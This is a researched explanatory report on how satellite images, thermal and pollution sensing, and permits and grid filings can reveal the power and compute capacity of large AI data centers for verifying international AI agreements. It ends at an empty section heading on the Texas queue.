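# Physical signs of large AI data centers as public evidence for agreements between rival states

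## Why large AI data centers leave traces that outsiders can read

An AI data center is a building or cluster of buildings that houses specialized AI chips. Companies use the chips to train AI models, by adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve, and then to run the finished models for users. The largest sites can draw more electricity than San Diego uses on average, and anyone who buys commercial satellite images can see them. Rival governments that want to limit AI, or at least to know how fast the other side is progressing, might therefore learn something about each other without asking permission. It is an open question whether they could learn enough to support an agreement between, say, the United States and China, and most of the evidence is recent.

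The idea came out of arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked what monitoring nuclear weapons could teach us about verifying a treaty on AI. Baker focused on training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, because rules on it seemed comparatively easy to verify. The proposal relied on mechanisms built into the chips, an approach Yonadav Shavit developed at about the same time, and inspectors would have to enter the data centers to confirm that the mechanisms were intact. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expanded the list to ten methods. Five of them don't need the consent of the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. In arms control, "national technical means" refers to a state's own satellites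 and other remote sensors, which monitor another state without entering it. Wasil and colleagues extended the term to cover all five methods.

Neither paper tested the methods on real sites. Public measurements came in November 2025, when Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on AI, released *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Its new database covered 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, the share had reached 46%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI did not build the database to detect violations of agreements. It finds many sites through company announcements and news stories, which a state would not supply for a site it wanted to hide.

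### Chips, heat and land

Training an AI model takes many chips because it requires a great deal of arithmetic. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and manufacturers rate their chips in operations per second (FLOP/s). "Compute" can mean either the processing capacity of such chips or the total number of operations spent on a task. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent leading model at around 1e26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A single Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, would need some 23,000 years to train Grok 4 at 35% of its rated speed. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

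The chips have to exchange results throughout a training run, so developers network them into a cluster, a set of chips linked closely enough to work on the same run. They pack the chips tightly to keep the connections short. A standard Nvidia rack is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that takes up about half a square meter of floor. It holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kW.

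Moving air cannot carry off that much heat from so small a space, so modern sites pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which flows to chillers or cooling towers that release the heat outdoors. This equipment is bulky and must stand in the open, usually around the building or on its roof. An analyst can count the units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that how much electricity the computers inside can use.

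Besides its cooling equipment, a large AI data center has a footprint, workforce and power supply that outsiders can observe. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. Backup diesel generators stand in rows beside the halls, and in the United States they normally require an air quality permit. A substation connects the site to the grid. Where the grid connection comes too slowly, companies generate their own electricity on site (behind-the-meter power), typically with natural gas turbines, which are also visible and need permits.

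This construction gives outsiders warning, but sometimes less than a year. When Epoch AI opened its database, it found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt (GW) of total power. xAI's second site in Memphis, Tennessee, moved faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 28, 2025. By September 8 xAI had installed 121 chillers, and by October 19 the first cluster was probably running. The company had started beside an existing building and put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to win approval sooner. A foreign government that expected two years between the start of construction and the first training run would probably have had less than eight months.

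### How large the largest sites are

Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data center. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 1,246 megawatts (MW). IT power is the electric power that the servers and network can draw, excluding cooling and other building loads. Matching the site's computing speed would take 1.475 million H100 chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power, and Stargate Abilene has 824 MW. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other loads raise the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. These figures are for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that.

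According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The first record holder on Epoch AI's list is a Google site of 80,000 H100e, and Colossus 2, a little over two years later, has eighteen times as much compute. Compute has grown faster than power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The two doubling times imply that compute per watt at the record sites grows about 1.4-fold each year, so a treaty limit written in megawatts would permit compute to grow at that rate unless the parties revised it.

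### From megawatts to a training run

No satellite can see a training run. An outsider who wants to know what a site could train has to start from its power and work through chips and speed to a total of arithmetic. Three formulas do this:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

H100e = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip / 1.979e15

FLOP = H100e × 1.979e15 × utilization × seconds

The factor of 1.74 covers everything in the computer rooms that draws power besides the AI chips: ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Epoch AI derives it from one Nvidia server design, the GB200 NVL72, and applies it to other makers' servers because it has no better figure for them. An H100's peak speed is 1.979e15 FLOP/s when it works with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure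 depends on sparsity, a shortcut that those runs do not use. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always below 100% because chips sit idle while data move between them.

A site with 300 MW of IT power, about a quarter of Colossus 2, could hold about 144,000 chips if each chip draws 1.2 kW, or about 2.1 kW with overhead. That is 2,000 of the racks described above. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100e, the site has 360,000 H100e. Running at 35% utilization for 90 days, it would perform about 1.9e27 FLOP, nearly four times the compute used to train Grok 4.

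| Quantity | Value in the example | Where an outsider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 300 MW | Estimate from visible cooling equipment, permits or company statements |
| Chip type | A recent Nvidia chip | Company disclosure, or an assumption from what the owner is known to buy |
| Power and speed per chip | 1.2 kW, 2.5 H100e | Manufacturer's data sheet, once the chip type is settled |
| Overhead | 1.74 | Calculation from one server design |
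| Utilization | 35% | Assumption |
| Duration | 90 days | Assumption |

Observers can count chillers and measure fans, but they have to infer the IT power. Epoch AI calculates that its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 214 to 420 MW in the example. An analyst who starts from a permit or grid application that gives the whole facility's power must first divide it by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of total power capacity to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

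Misidentifying the chips can throw off a compute estimate more than miscounting a chiller. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips there, while Oracle, which owns the Abilene hardware, uses Nvidia's. The gap between power and compute is wider in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI but only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2.

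Colossus 2 provides a test of the first formula. Epoch AI estimated that the 121 chillers in place there in September 2025 could support 200 MW. If that figure is IT power and each chip draws 1.2 kW, the formula gives about 96,000 chips. The company's filing for its public share offering later put the first cluster at about 110,000, so an estimate based on the chillers alone would have been about 13% too low. This was an easy case because Musk had talked about the site in public and nobody had tried to disguise the cooling.

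Utilization and run length are harder to determine from outside. The assumed values look reasonable when compared with Grok 4, since 100,000 H100e at 35% utilization would reach 5e26 FLOP in about 84 days. But 20% utilization for 146 days gives the same total, so the match confirms neither value. The 300 MW site would perform 9e26 FLOP at 25% utilization over 60 days, and 3.3e27 at 45% over 120 days. Including the error in the power estimate widens the range to 7e26–4.7e27. With an estimate that loose, outsiders could tell that a site can carry out a run of about 1e27 FLOP, which a small data center could not, but they couldn't settle a dispute over whether a rival had exceeded a limit by 20%.

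Even a perfect figure would measure what a site could do, not how its owner uses it. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs, and serving users takes up capacity too. The FLOP total is therefore best read as an upper limit on a single training run at that site. A company could exceed that limit by connecting distant sites with fiber-optic cable and training one model across them, which is known as decentralized training. When Epoch AI opened its database, its best guess was that training at a single site would remain the norm for two years, but it called this far from certain.

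Under the same assumptions, a training run of 1e26 FLOP, Ostrovsky's figure for a recent leading model, needs only about 19,000 H100e for 90 days, or 7,400 chips and roughly 15 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes American sites only if they are roughly 100 MW or larger at full size, and smaller sites are harder to find. The physical signs are therefore strongest for sites many times larger than a developer would need to repeat a run of that size within three months.

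### Checks and triggers

How much error two states can tolerate in such observations depends on how they use them. One use is as a check, which tests whether a party is keeping a commitment already in force. Suppose the United States and China had each promised to keep every site below 500 MW of IT power. If American satellites photographed a Chinese site with enough cooling for 900 MW, the photograph would be a check, and China would have failed it. Cooling for 600 MW would not settle whether China had broken its promise, since the site's actual IT power could easily be below 500 MW.

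Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable warning signs", where early means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The builders of Colossus 2 brought a first cluster into operation in less than eight months. If a violator built as quickly, a monitoring state would have only months to notice the construction, identify it and respond.

A trigger is an observation that, by prior agreement, puts a conditional commitment into effect. A conditional commitment is a promise to act or refrain from acting that binds only if a stated condition comes true. For instance, the United States might promise to stop enlarging its biggest data centers once satellite images showed that China had stopped building at its own. The United States would have no obligation until those images existed. Baker gives another example of a conditional rule: developers should stop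 training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. But that condition concerns the model's behavior, which photographs of a building can't establish.

The incentive to deceive also changes. Under a cap, a state that wants to cheat has to hide a large site or make it look small. Under the promise to halt construction, China could gain by leaving the cranes idle at its best-known sites while building elsewhere. The United States would then have read the images correctly but still be bound, even though China had never really met the condition.

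## Satellite, aerial and thermal images

An analyst must confirm that a building is a data center before counting its cooling units. From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, since both are huge and have flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has also published a guide to reading satellite images of nuclear sites, describes the equipment in more detail in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Backup generators appear as thin, evenly spaced boxes without fans. Cooling towers have a few large round fans, each several feet across, while air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans in a grid. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks that look like circles from overhead. A large building with only trucks and loading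 areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

FAS drew these patterns mostly from American sites and treats them as guidelines. American substations usually stand in the open on gray concrete lots. Chinese operators often put theirs inside a plain rectangular building, where the outgoing cables are the only visible sign, and some operators in the United Arab Emirates do the same because of the heat. An analyst who has learned from sites in Texas and Ohio could therefore miss the substation, one of the three main clues, at a Chinese site.

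### What each image can show

The resolution of an image is the length of ground that one pixel covers. FAS recommends a resolution of 50 cm or finer for recognizing equipment, and finer than 30 cm for the small fans on chillers. Images at 10 m are enough for Epoch AI to identify land clearing and new buildings.

| Feature | How it looks from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead the analyst |
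|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, new buildings, roofs | Bare ground, then a large pale rectangle | 10 m | Other large construction projects look the same |
| Substation | Gray lot with steel frames and transformers | 50 cm | It may be indoors, or serve a neighboring site |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin boxes without fans | 50 cm | Their capacity may be well below the site's peak load |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | 50 cm | Other cooling equipment with large fans |
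| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or better | Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, out of sight |

The 10 m images are free and come from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites that pass over the same place every five days, according to Imago's *Satellite imagery data*, a British university guide. Epoch AI finds that a low-resolution image is available about every three days, though clouds can spoil it. A fan 5.5 m across fills about half the width of a Sentinel-2 pixel, so nobody can count fans in these images. In a 30 cm image, the same fan is 18 pixels wide.

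Commercial images sharp enough for counting cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. FAS says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, which it considers prohibitive for many independent researchers. The expense would be minor for a government. At $3,000 an image, monthly photographs of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $3.6 million a year, compared with an estimated $31 billion to build and equip the Abilene site alone.

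Private researchers therefore work with long gaps between images. Epoch AI lists five high-resolution images of Abilene and three of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and fills the gaps with free images, permits and company statements. A state with its own satellites could photograph sites far more often, so it should date construction with smaller errors than those described below.

### From fans to megawatts

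Epoch AI focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, called cooling "a very useful clue" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The analyst begins by identifying the type of cooling, because a cooling tower, which evaporates water, can remove far more heat per fan than a chiller, which blows air over coils. The next step is to count the units and their fans and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space each unit occupies. Epoch AI has collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. These models turn the measurements into an estimate of the heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

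IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. The cooling system has to remove more heat than the IT equipment gives off, but not as much as the whole facility's power draw, so the overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

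The method worked well for one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and used its model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's rule of thumb is 3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton, and one such ton removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the estimate from the photograph.

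The permit confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but not the building's IT power. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2 (the peak PUE that Epoch AI assumes for Google), the formula would give 175 to 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 79 MW for each of the three finished buildings and doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips. An analyst who had only the photograph and assumed that the towers were sized for the computers inside would have estimated more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

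Epoch AI compared six figures for the facility power of each building at Abilene. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The figures ranged from 139 MW, 5% below that value, to 190 MW, 29% above it.

In September 2026 Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that this equals the IT power per building that the site's developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. Agreement between two companies in the same project is weaker evidence than an outside measurement would be. But the figure is also consistent with the 147 MW estimate, since 147 divided by 103 is 1.43, close to the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for such sites. A foreign observer of a secretive site might be able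 to estimate power from the chillers and the substation, but have no company statements to check the estimate against.

FAS used a satellite image to estimate how much power a newer substation would supply at Colossus, xAI's older site in Memphis. The substation looked about the same size as another one there that the local utility had said would supply 150 MW, so FAS inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcements agree with that estimate, but the utility had published the expected increase months before the date of the image, so this was not a blind test. FAS warns that exact estimates of this kind may not be feasible.

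### How far the estimates can be trusted

Epoch AI's cooling model gave nearly perfect estimates in the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases Epoch had a reference value for power, such as one calculated from the number of chips at the site, and the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

That range probably understates the model's error on a new site. In November 2025 Epoch AI reported larger differences, of up to a factor of 1.5, and then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates. A fairer test would use sites left out of the tuning, preferably including some outside the United States, where most of the sites in the database are.

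Epoch AI says 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a more useful figure for an agreement. About 20 of 99 sites would therefore have estimates that miss by more. If the errors were independent, many would cancel in a national total, so outsiders could check a limit on a country's combined capacity more accurately than a limit on each site. A mistake repeated at every site, such as assuming the wrong cooling overhead, would not cancel.

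Even larger errors are physically possible. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Fan speed is an important factor, and FAS notes that satellite images cannot show it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice when it identified the equipment correctly.

When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a building at Microsoft's Fairwater data center, it got 1.5 GW, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which also have large fans but remove much less heat. In November 2025, Epoch AI still put each building at around a gigawatt in *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles*, noting that this estimate was more speculative than its others. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft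 Fairwater Wisconsin* listed Building 1's IT power as 369 MW. Adding 40% for cooling and other loads brings the building to about half a gigawatt, a third of the first result.

The analysts noticed the error because the answer was implausible for a building that size. A mistake of 50% would have been harder to catch. The newer estimate relies on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips, and its listed sources no longer include the cooling model. *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04*, from SynMax, a company that sells data on energy and construction, gives a much lower figure for Fairwater, 114 MW for the two halls of the first facility. SynMax and Epoch AI may be counting different things, but two governments that disagreed by a factor of three about the same site would have a serious dispute.

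The cooling model does not work for some buildings. The standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves such buildings out of its model and expects the design to become less viable as companies pack chips more densely.

### Checking a developer's claims at Ajman

Images are more reliable for showing what someone has built, and FAS found a case in the United Arab Emirates where they contradicted the builder's claims. Khazna, the largest data center construction firm in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman in October 2024. FAS tracked the site from May 2024 to November 2025 using only free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

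Satellite images support Khazna's first claim, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground where the eastern part of the hall would stand. The steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April announcement it moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026.

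FAS knew where to look, and Khazna had little reason to hide the site. Khazna exaggerated its progress, as a firm courting customers might, but a state under a limit on data centers would want to understate its own. The same images would expose either kind of false statement about something visible from above. To check a promise to stop building, outsiders would look for signs that construction had continued. A pause in construction can be temporary. Epoch AI saw Microsoft pause the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, but Microsoft later enlarged its plans for the site.

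### Whether the computers are running

A finished building may sit idle for months. Fairwater's Building 1 looked complete on January 28, 2026, but Microsoft said it began operating on April 16. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 appeared finished on March 24, 2026, but Epoch AI saw fewer cars parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2, which suggested that Buildings 3 and 4 were still starting up. Epoch AI eventually estimated that they opened on May 23, partly because Oracle had written in April that only 200 MW was operational.

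Epoch AI had even less evidence for Abilene's last two buildings. Its latest high-resolution image dates from July 27, and in September Oracle did not say when they would open. Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 had from a similar stage, so it counted both buildings as operational from November 1. A quarter of the site's 824 MW is therefore a forecast that nobody outside the project has confirmed.

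Other sensors can help, and the best independent test measured air pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), and Colossus 2 gets its power from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) looked for the plant's exhaust with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures pollution over the United States every hour.

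Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, which is too coarse to show the plant. The researchers collected the cloud-free images for each two-week period and rotated them so that the wind always blew in the same direction. This lined up the plumes, and averaging the images then removed much of the random noise. The researchers also subtracted the Memphis area's normal pollution, measured before the turbines arrived. To check the results, they applied a similar method to seven American power plants that have monitors in their smokestacks. The satellite estimates for those plants were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers corrected the Southaven figures accordingly.

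TEMPO first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of NOx per hour. Emissions averaged 870 kg per hour after February 2026 and peaked at about 1,250 in August. They rose later than the installed turbine capacity, which suggests that SpaceXAI ran only some of the turbines at first. A photograph of the turbines could not have shown this. However, Epoch AI had already judged from images and public statements that the first cluster was probably running by October 19, about two months before TEMPO detected the plant.

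This method works only for power plants with high emissions. Gauld and colleagues calculate that the 41 permanent turbines planned for the site would emit about 47 kg per hour with proper emission controls, which TEMPO could not detect. A data center that runs on grid electricity has no plume of its own. TEMPO also cannot observe China, although the researchers expect that satellites with global coverage could support similar work. A plume shows that a plant is making electricity, but outsiders would still have to establish that the electricity goes to AI chips.

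Thermal cameras could in principle show whether a data center's cooling is running. An environmental group flew over Memphis in April 2025 and found 33 of 35 xAI turbines giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). Most other published evidence comes from companies that sell thermal images. SynMax flew a drone over Fairwater on August 20, 2026, and found that parts of one hall's cooling array were clearly warm while other parts were close to air temperature. It concluded that the hall was running at partial load. Microsoft had announced two months earlier that the facility was fully operational, so SynMax knew roughly what to expect.

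The flight still shows what can go wrong. The midday sun had warmed the concrete and idle equipment, which reduced the contrast with the working machines. The neighboring hall gave no strong signal, even though Microsoft had declared it operational, because its cooling units are mounted on its sides, mostly hidden from an overhead camera. An analyst unaware of that design might have reported that the hall was switched off. In any case, a rival state would not let a foreign drone fly over its data centers, so monitoring would have to rely on satellites.

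SatVu, a London company, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that thermal satellite images with 3.5 m resolution can show a site going live days or weeks before public announcements, but it gives no error rate. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the company had no satellite in orbit when it promoted the idea, and its sample image, of a bitcoin mine in Texas, came from an earlier satellite whose camera had since failed. SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026. FAS thinks the satellite's resolution is probably high enough to show useful features, but leaves testing to future research.

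Coarser thermal data can lead to false conclusions. Research led by the University of Cambridge used NASA measurements of land surface temperature and found average warming of about 2 °C around more than 6,000 data centers (reported in Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, points out that the researchers only implicitly attributed this warming to waste heat from cooling systems. The blogger Andy Masley objects that the satellites may just be measuring the hot surfaces of buildings that replaced open land. If Masley is right, an empty data center would look warm too. Convincing thermal evidence would need to show heat at the cooling units and a change from before the site opened.

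### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024 the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary of their argument, it is hard to tell the number of chips, their type or the power consumption from an image. These details matter most for a limit on AI.

FAS concedes that cameras cannot see indoor hardware but argues that images can still verify construction and allow broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's later results support this for power capacity, at least at sites with visible cooling. However, a site may use less power than its capacity, and the thermal and pollution evidence so far is better for telling whether a site is active than for estimating how much power its computers use.

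Analysts usually calculate the number of chips from the IT power, so any error in the power estimate carries over to the chip count. FAS suggests a more direct method. Photographs of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, might show how many rows of racks the builder has planned. FAS doesn't report trying this on a real site. The method would also require an image from the right few weeks, and it would miss any later change to the layout.

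Heim and Pilz's point about the type of chip is the hardest to answer, as Google's Omaha site shows. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each of the site's three finished buildings at 79 MW. Yet it estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, added about 40,000 H100e, the second 48,000 and the third, which opened in mid-2026, 111,000. It expects a fifth building with the same power to add about 400,000 in 2028. The estimates differ because of the chip generation Epoch AI assumes Google was installing at the time, and nothing visible on the roof confirms that assumption.

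The same cooling towers in a photograph could serve the equivalent of 40,000 H100 chips or, in a few years, ten times as many. Google could also replace old chips with new ones in an existing building, and the outside would look the same if the new racks needed no extra cooling. A treaty limit in megawatts would avoid arguments about chip type, but verifying a limit on compute would require evidence about the chips from another source.

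### How much warning an observer gets

Building a data center normally takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to FAS. Satellite observers miss the planning stage and first see the project when land is cleared. The table gives Epoch AI's dates for the first building or cluster at four American sites.

| Site | Land clearing begins | Image or log shows cooling in place | Operation begins | Time from land clearing | Time from visible cooling |
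|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb. 28, 2025 | Sept. 8, 2025 | Oct. 19, 2025 (probable) | Under 8 months | 6 weeks |
| Stargate Abilene | May 31, 2024 | June 28, 2025 | Sept. 26, 2025 | 16 months | 3 months |
| Google Omaha | Nov. 25, 2021 | About Nov. 2023 | April 8, 2024 (inferred) | 28 months | 5 months |
| Microsoft Fairwater | July 14, 2023 | Sept. 26, 2025 | April 16, 2026 | 33 months | Under 7 months |

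The longer intervals are reassuring only if the observer already knows what the builder is constructing. Cleared land could become a warehouse or a factory. In May 2024 the future Ajman site was two fenced construction yards and some storage units, and Khazna had not announced anything there. Observers can identify an AI data center from images with some confidence only once the cooling units, generators and substation begin to appear. At these four sites, that left between six weeks and seven months of warning. The actual warning time may have been somewhat longer, because workers could have installed the equipment well before the image that shows it was taken.

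Some of the dates are assumptions too. Epoch AI found no announcement for the opening of the Omaha building, so it inferred the date from how long the roof and outside equipment had looked complete. Where it lacks better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power is still missing. The 150 days are the usual time for fitting out the interior and installing racks. A government in a hurry might finish sooner. Some companies already build very quickly, and SynMax tracked one Meta project that went from land clearing to its first structures in eight weeks.

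Observers get much more notice of additions to a known site. In May 2026 Epoch AI could see Microsoft preparing the ground at Fairwater for nine more buildings, and estimated they would open in May 2028. Those buildings would increase the site's compute about tenfold. Because observers already know what the first building is for, they don't have to wait for the fans to appear before identifying the others.

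## Permits, grid connection requests and power contracts

Before land clearing shows up in satellite images, an American developer has usually secured the site and asked a utility for electricity, and may have negotiated a tax break with the county. Each of these steps can leave a public document. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) note in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that it can take more than four years to get from a land purchase to a finished data center. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. A rival government that reads these documents could learn of a project years before its cooling units appear, but many of the projects will never be built.

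### What a project files, and when

| Document | Who files it | What it reveals | When it usually appears | Where outsiders can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land deal, rezoning or tax agreement | Developer, often through a subsidiary | Location, acreage, sometimes the planned investment | Up to four years or more before opening | County records, council agendas, federal land records |
| Interconnection request | Developer | Megawatts wanted and target date | Years before opening | Grid operators' reports, mostly as totals |
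| Power purchase agreement | Electricity buyer and producer | Megawatts, power plant, length of contract | At any stage | Press releases, investor filings, some utility regulators' records |
| Air permit | Owner of the generators or turbines | Number, type and size of engines, often a site plan | Around the start of construction | State or county environmental agency |
| Building permit | Developer or builder | Address, floor plans, number of buildings | Shortly before work on each building | City or county permit database |

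Land records are the first to show a site's location. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* counts 17 campuses and 13 broader AI infrastructure projects among the proposals for federal land. Tax agreements can add details about a site and its owner. Epoch AI's list of useful sources includes one for the Goodnight data center, a project by Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene.

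An interconnection request is an application to connect a large new load or power plant to the grid. The grid operator or utility then studies whether its lines can carry the extra power. Outsiders can usually see how much power developers want across a region, but can less easily find out who wants it and where.

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular producer. The parties generally keep the text private and announce only a few headline figures. Those figures are weak evidence about any one site, because a company can buy power from a wind farm in one county to cover its consumption in another. Contracts for computing capacity can also leave the site unspecified. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW by October 2026, but only about 5.9 to 9.6 GW of that was for specific sites.

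Gas contracts can also indicate the size of a data center's power plant. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a campus in southern New Mexico with its own power plant, as part of OpenAI's Stargate program. A pipeline would deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. One dekatherm holds about 293 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the pipeline would supply 4.9 GW of heat. Simple gas turbines, at roughly 35% efficiency, would turn that into 1.7 GW of electricity, and fuel cells, at about 50%, would produce 2.4 GW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* puts the plant at 2.45 GW. An analyst could therefore estimate the plant's size from the pipeline company's application, without relying on Oracle.

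### From generators to megawatts

An application for an air permit gives the number of backup diesel generators and the capacity of each. The arithmetic is simple:

Backup power = number of generators × capacity per generator

Suppose an application lists 100 generators of 3 MW each, or 300 MW in total. If the owner sized them to carry the whole site at its peak, the facility's peak power is about 300 MW. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 214 MW of IT power.

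But the owner may not have bought enough generators to cover the full load. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a company can save a training run's progress at intervals and resume after an outage, so it may not think full backup is worth paying for. If the 100 generators covered only 40% of the load, the site could draw 750 MW, or 536 MW of IT power. An inspector who assumed full backup would then believe that the site was far below a 500 MW limit when it was above it.

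Permits for turbines that run all day can also understate a plant's size, as in the New Mexico project. American rules are stricter for plants that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant per year. The applicant divided the power plant into an eastern and a western half and requested annual limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. State reviewers found that the halves could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Anyone who estimated the eastern half's output from its requested limit would have arrived at less than half its potential. An AI agreement with a power limit for each site would give builders the same incentive to split a large site into smaller ones.

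The application for the western half listed 34 turbines of two different models, "depending on availability for purchase", so readers could not have calculated the exact capacity. Oracle withdrew both applications on April 27, 2026, about five months after the state received them, and applied to use fuel cells instead.

The public record was more useful for predicting when the site would open. In March the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and on May 15 federal regulators began a longer review. Oracle still told investors on June 10 that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029. They may be too pessimistic, but anyone following the pipeline case had good reason to doubt Oracle's date before the company announced it.

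Building permits come last, often one building at a time. They can confirm an address or show how many buildings the developer plans, but each permit describes the project at one point in time, and the project keeps changing. According to Epoch AI, a site's real capacity may already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time a new permit or image shows it above 1 GW.

### The Texas queue

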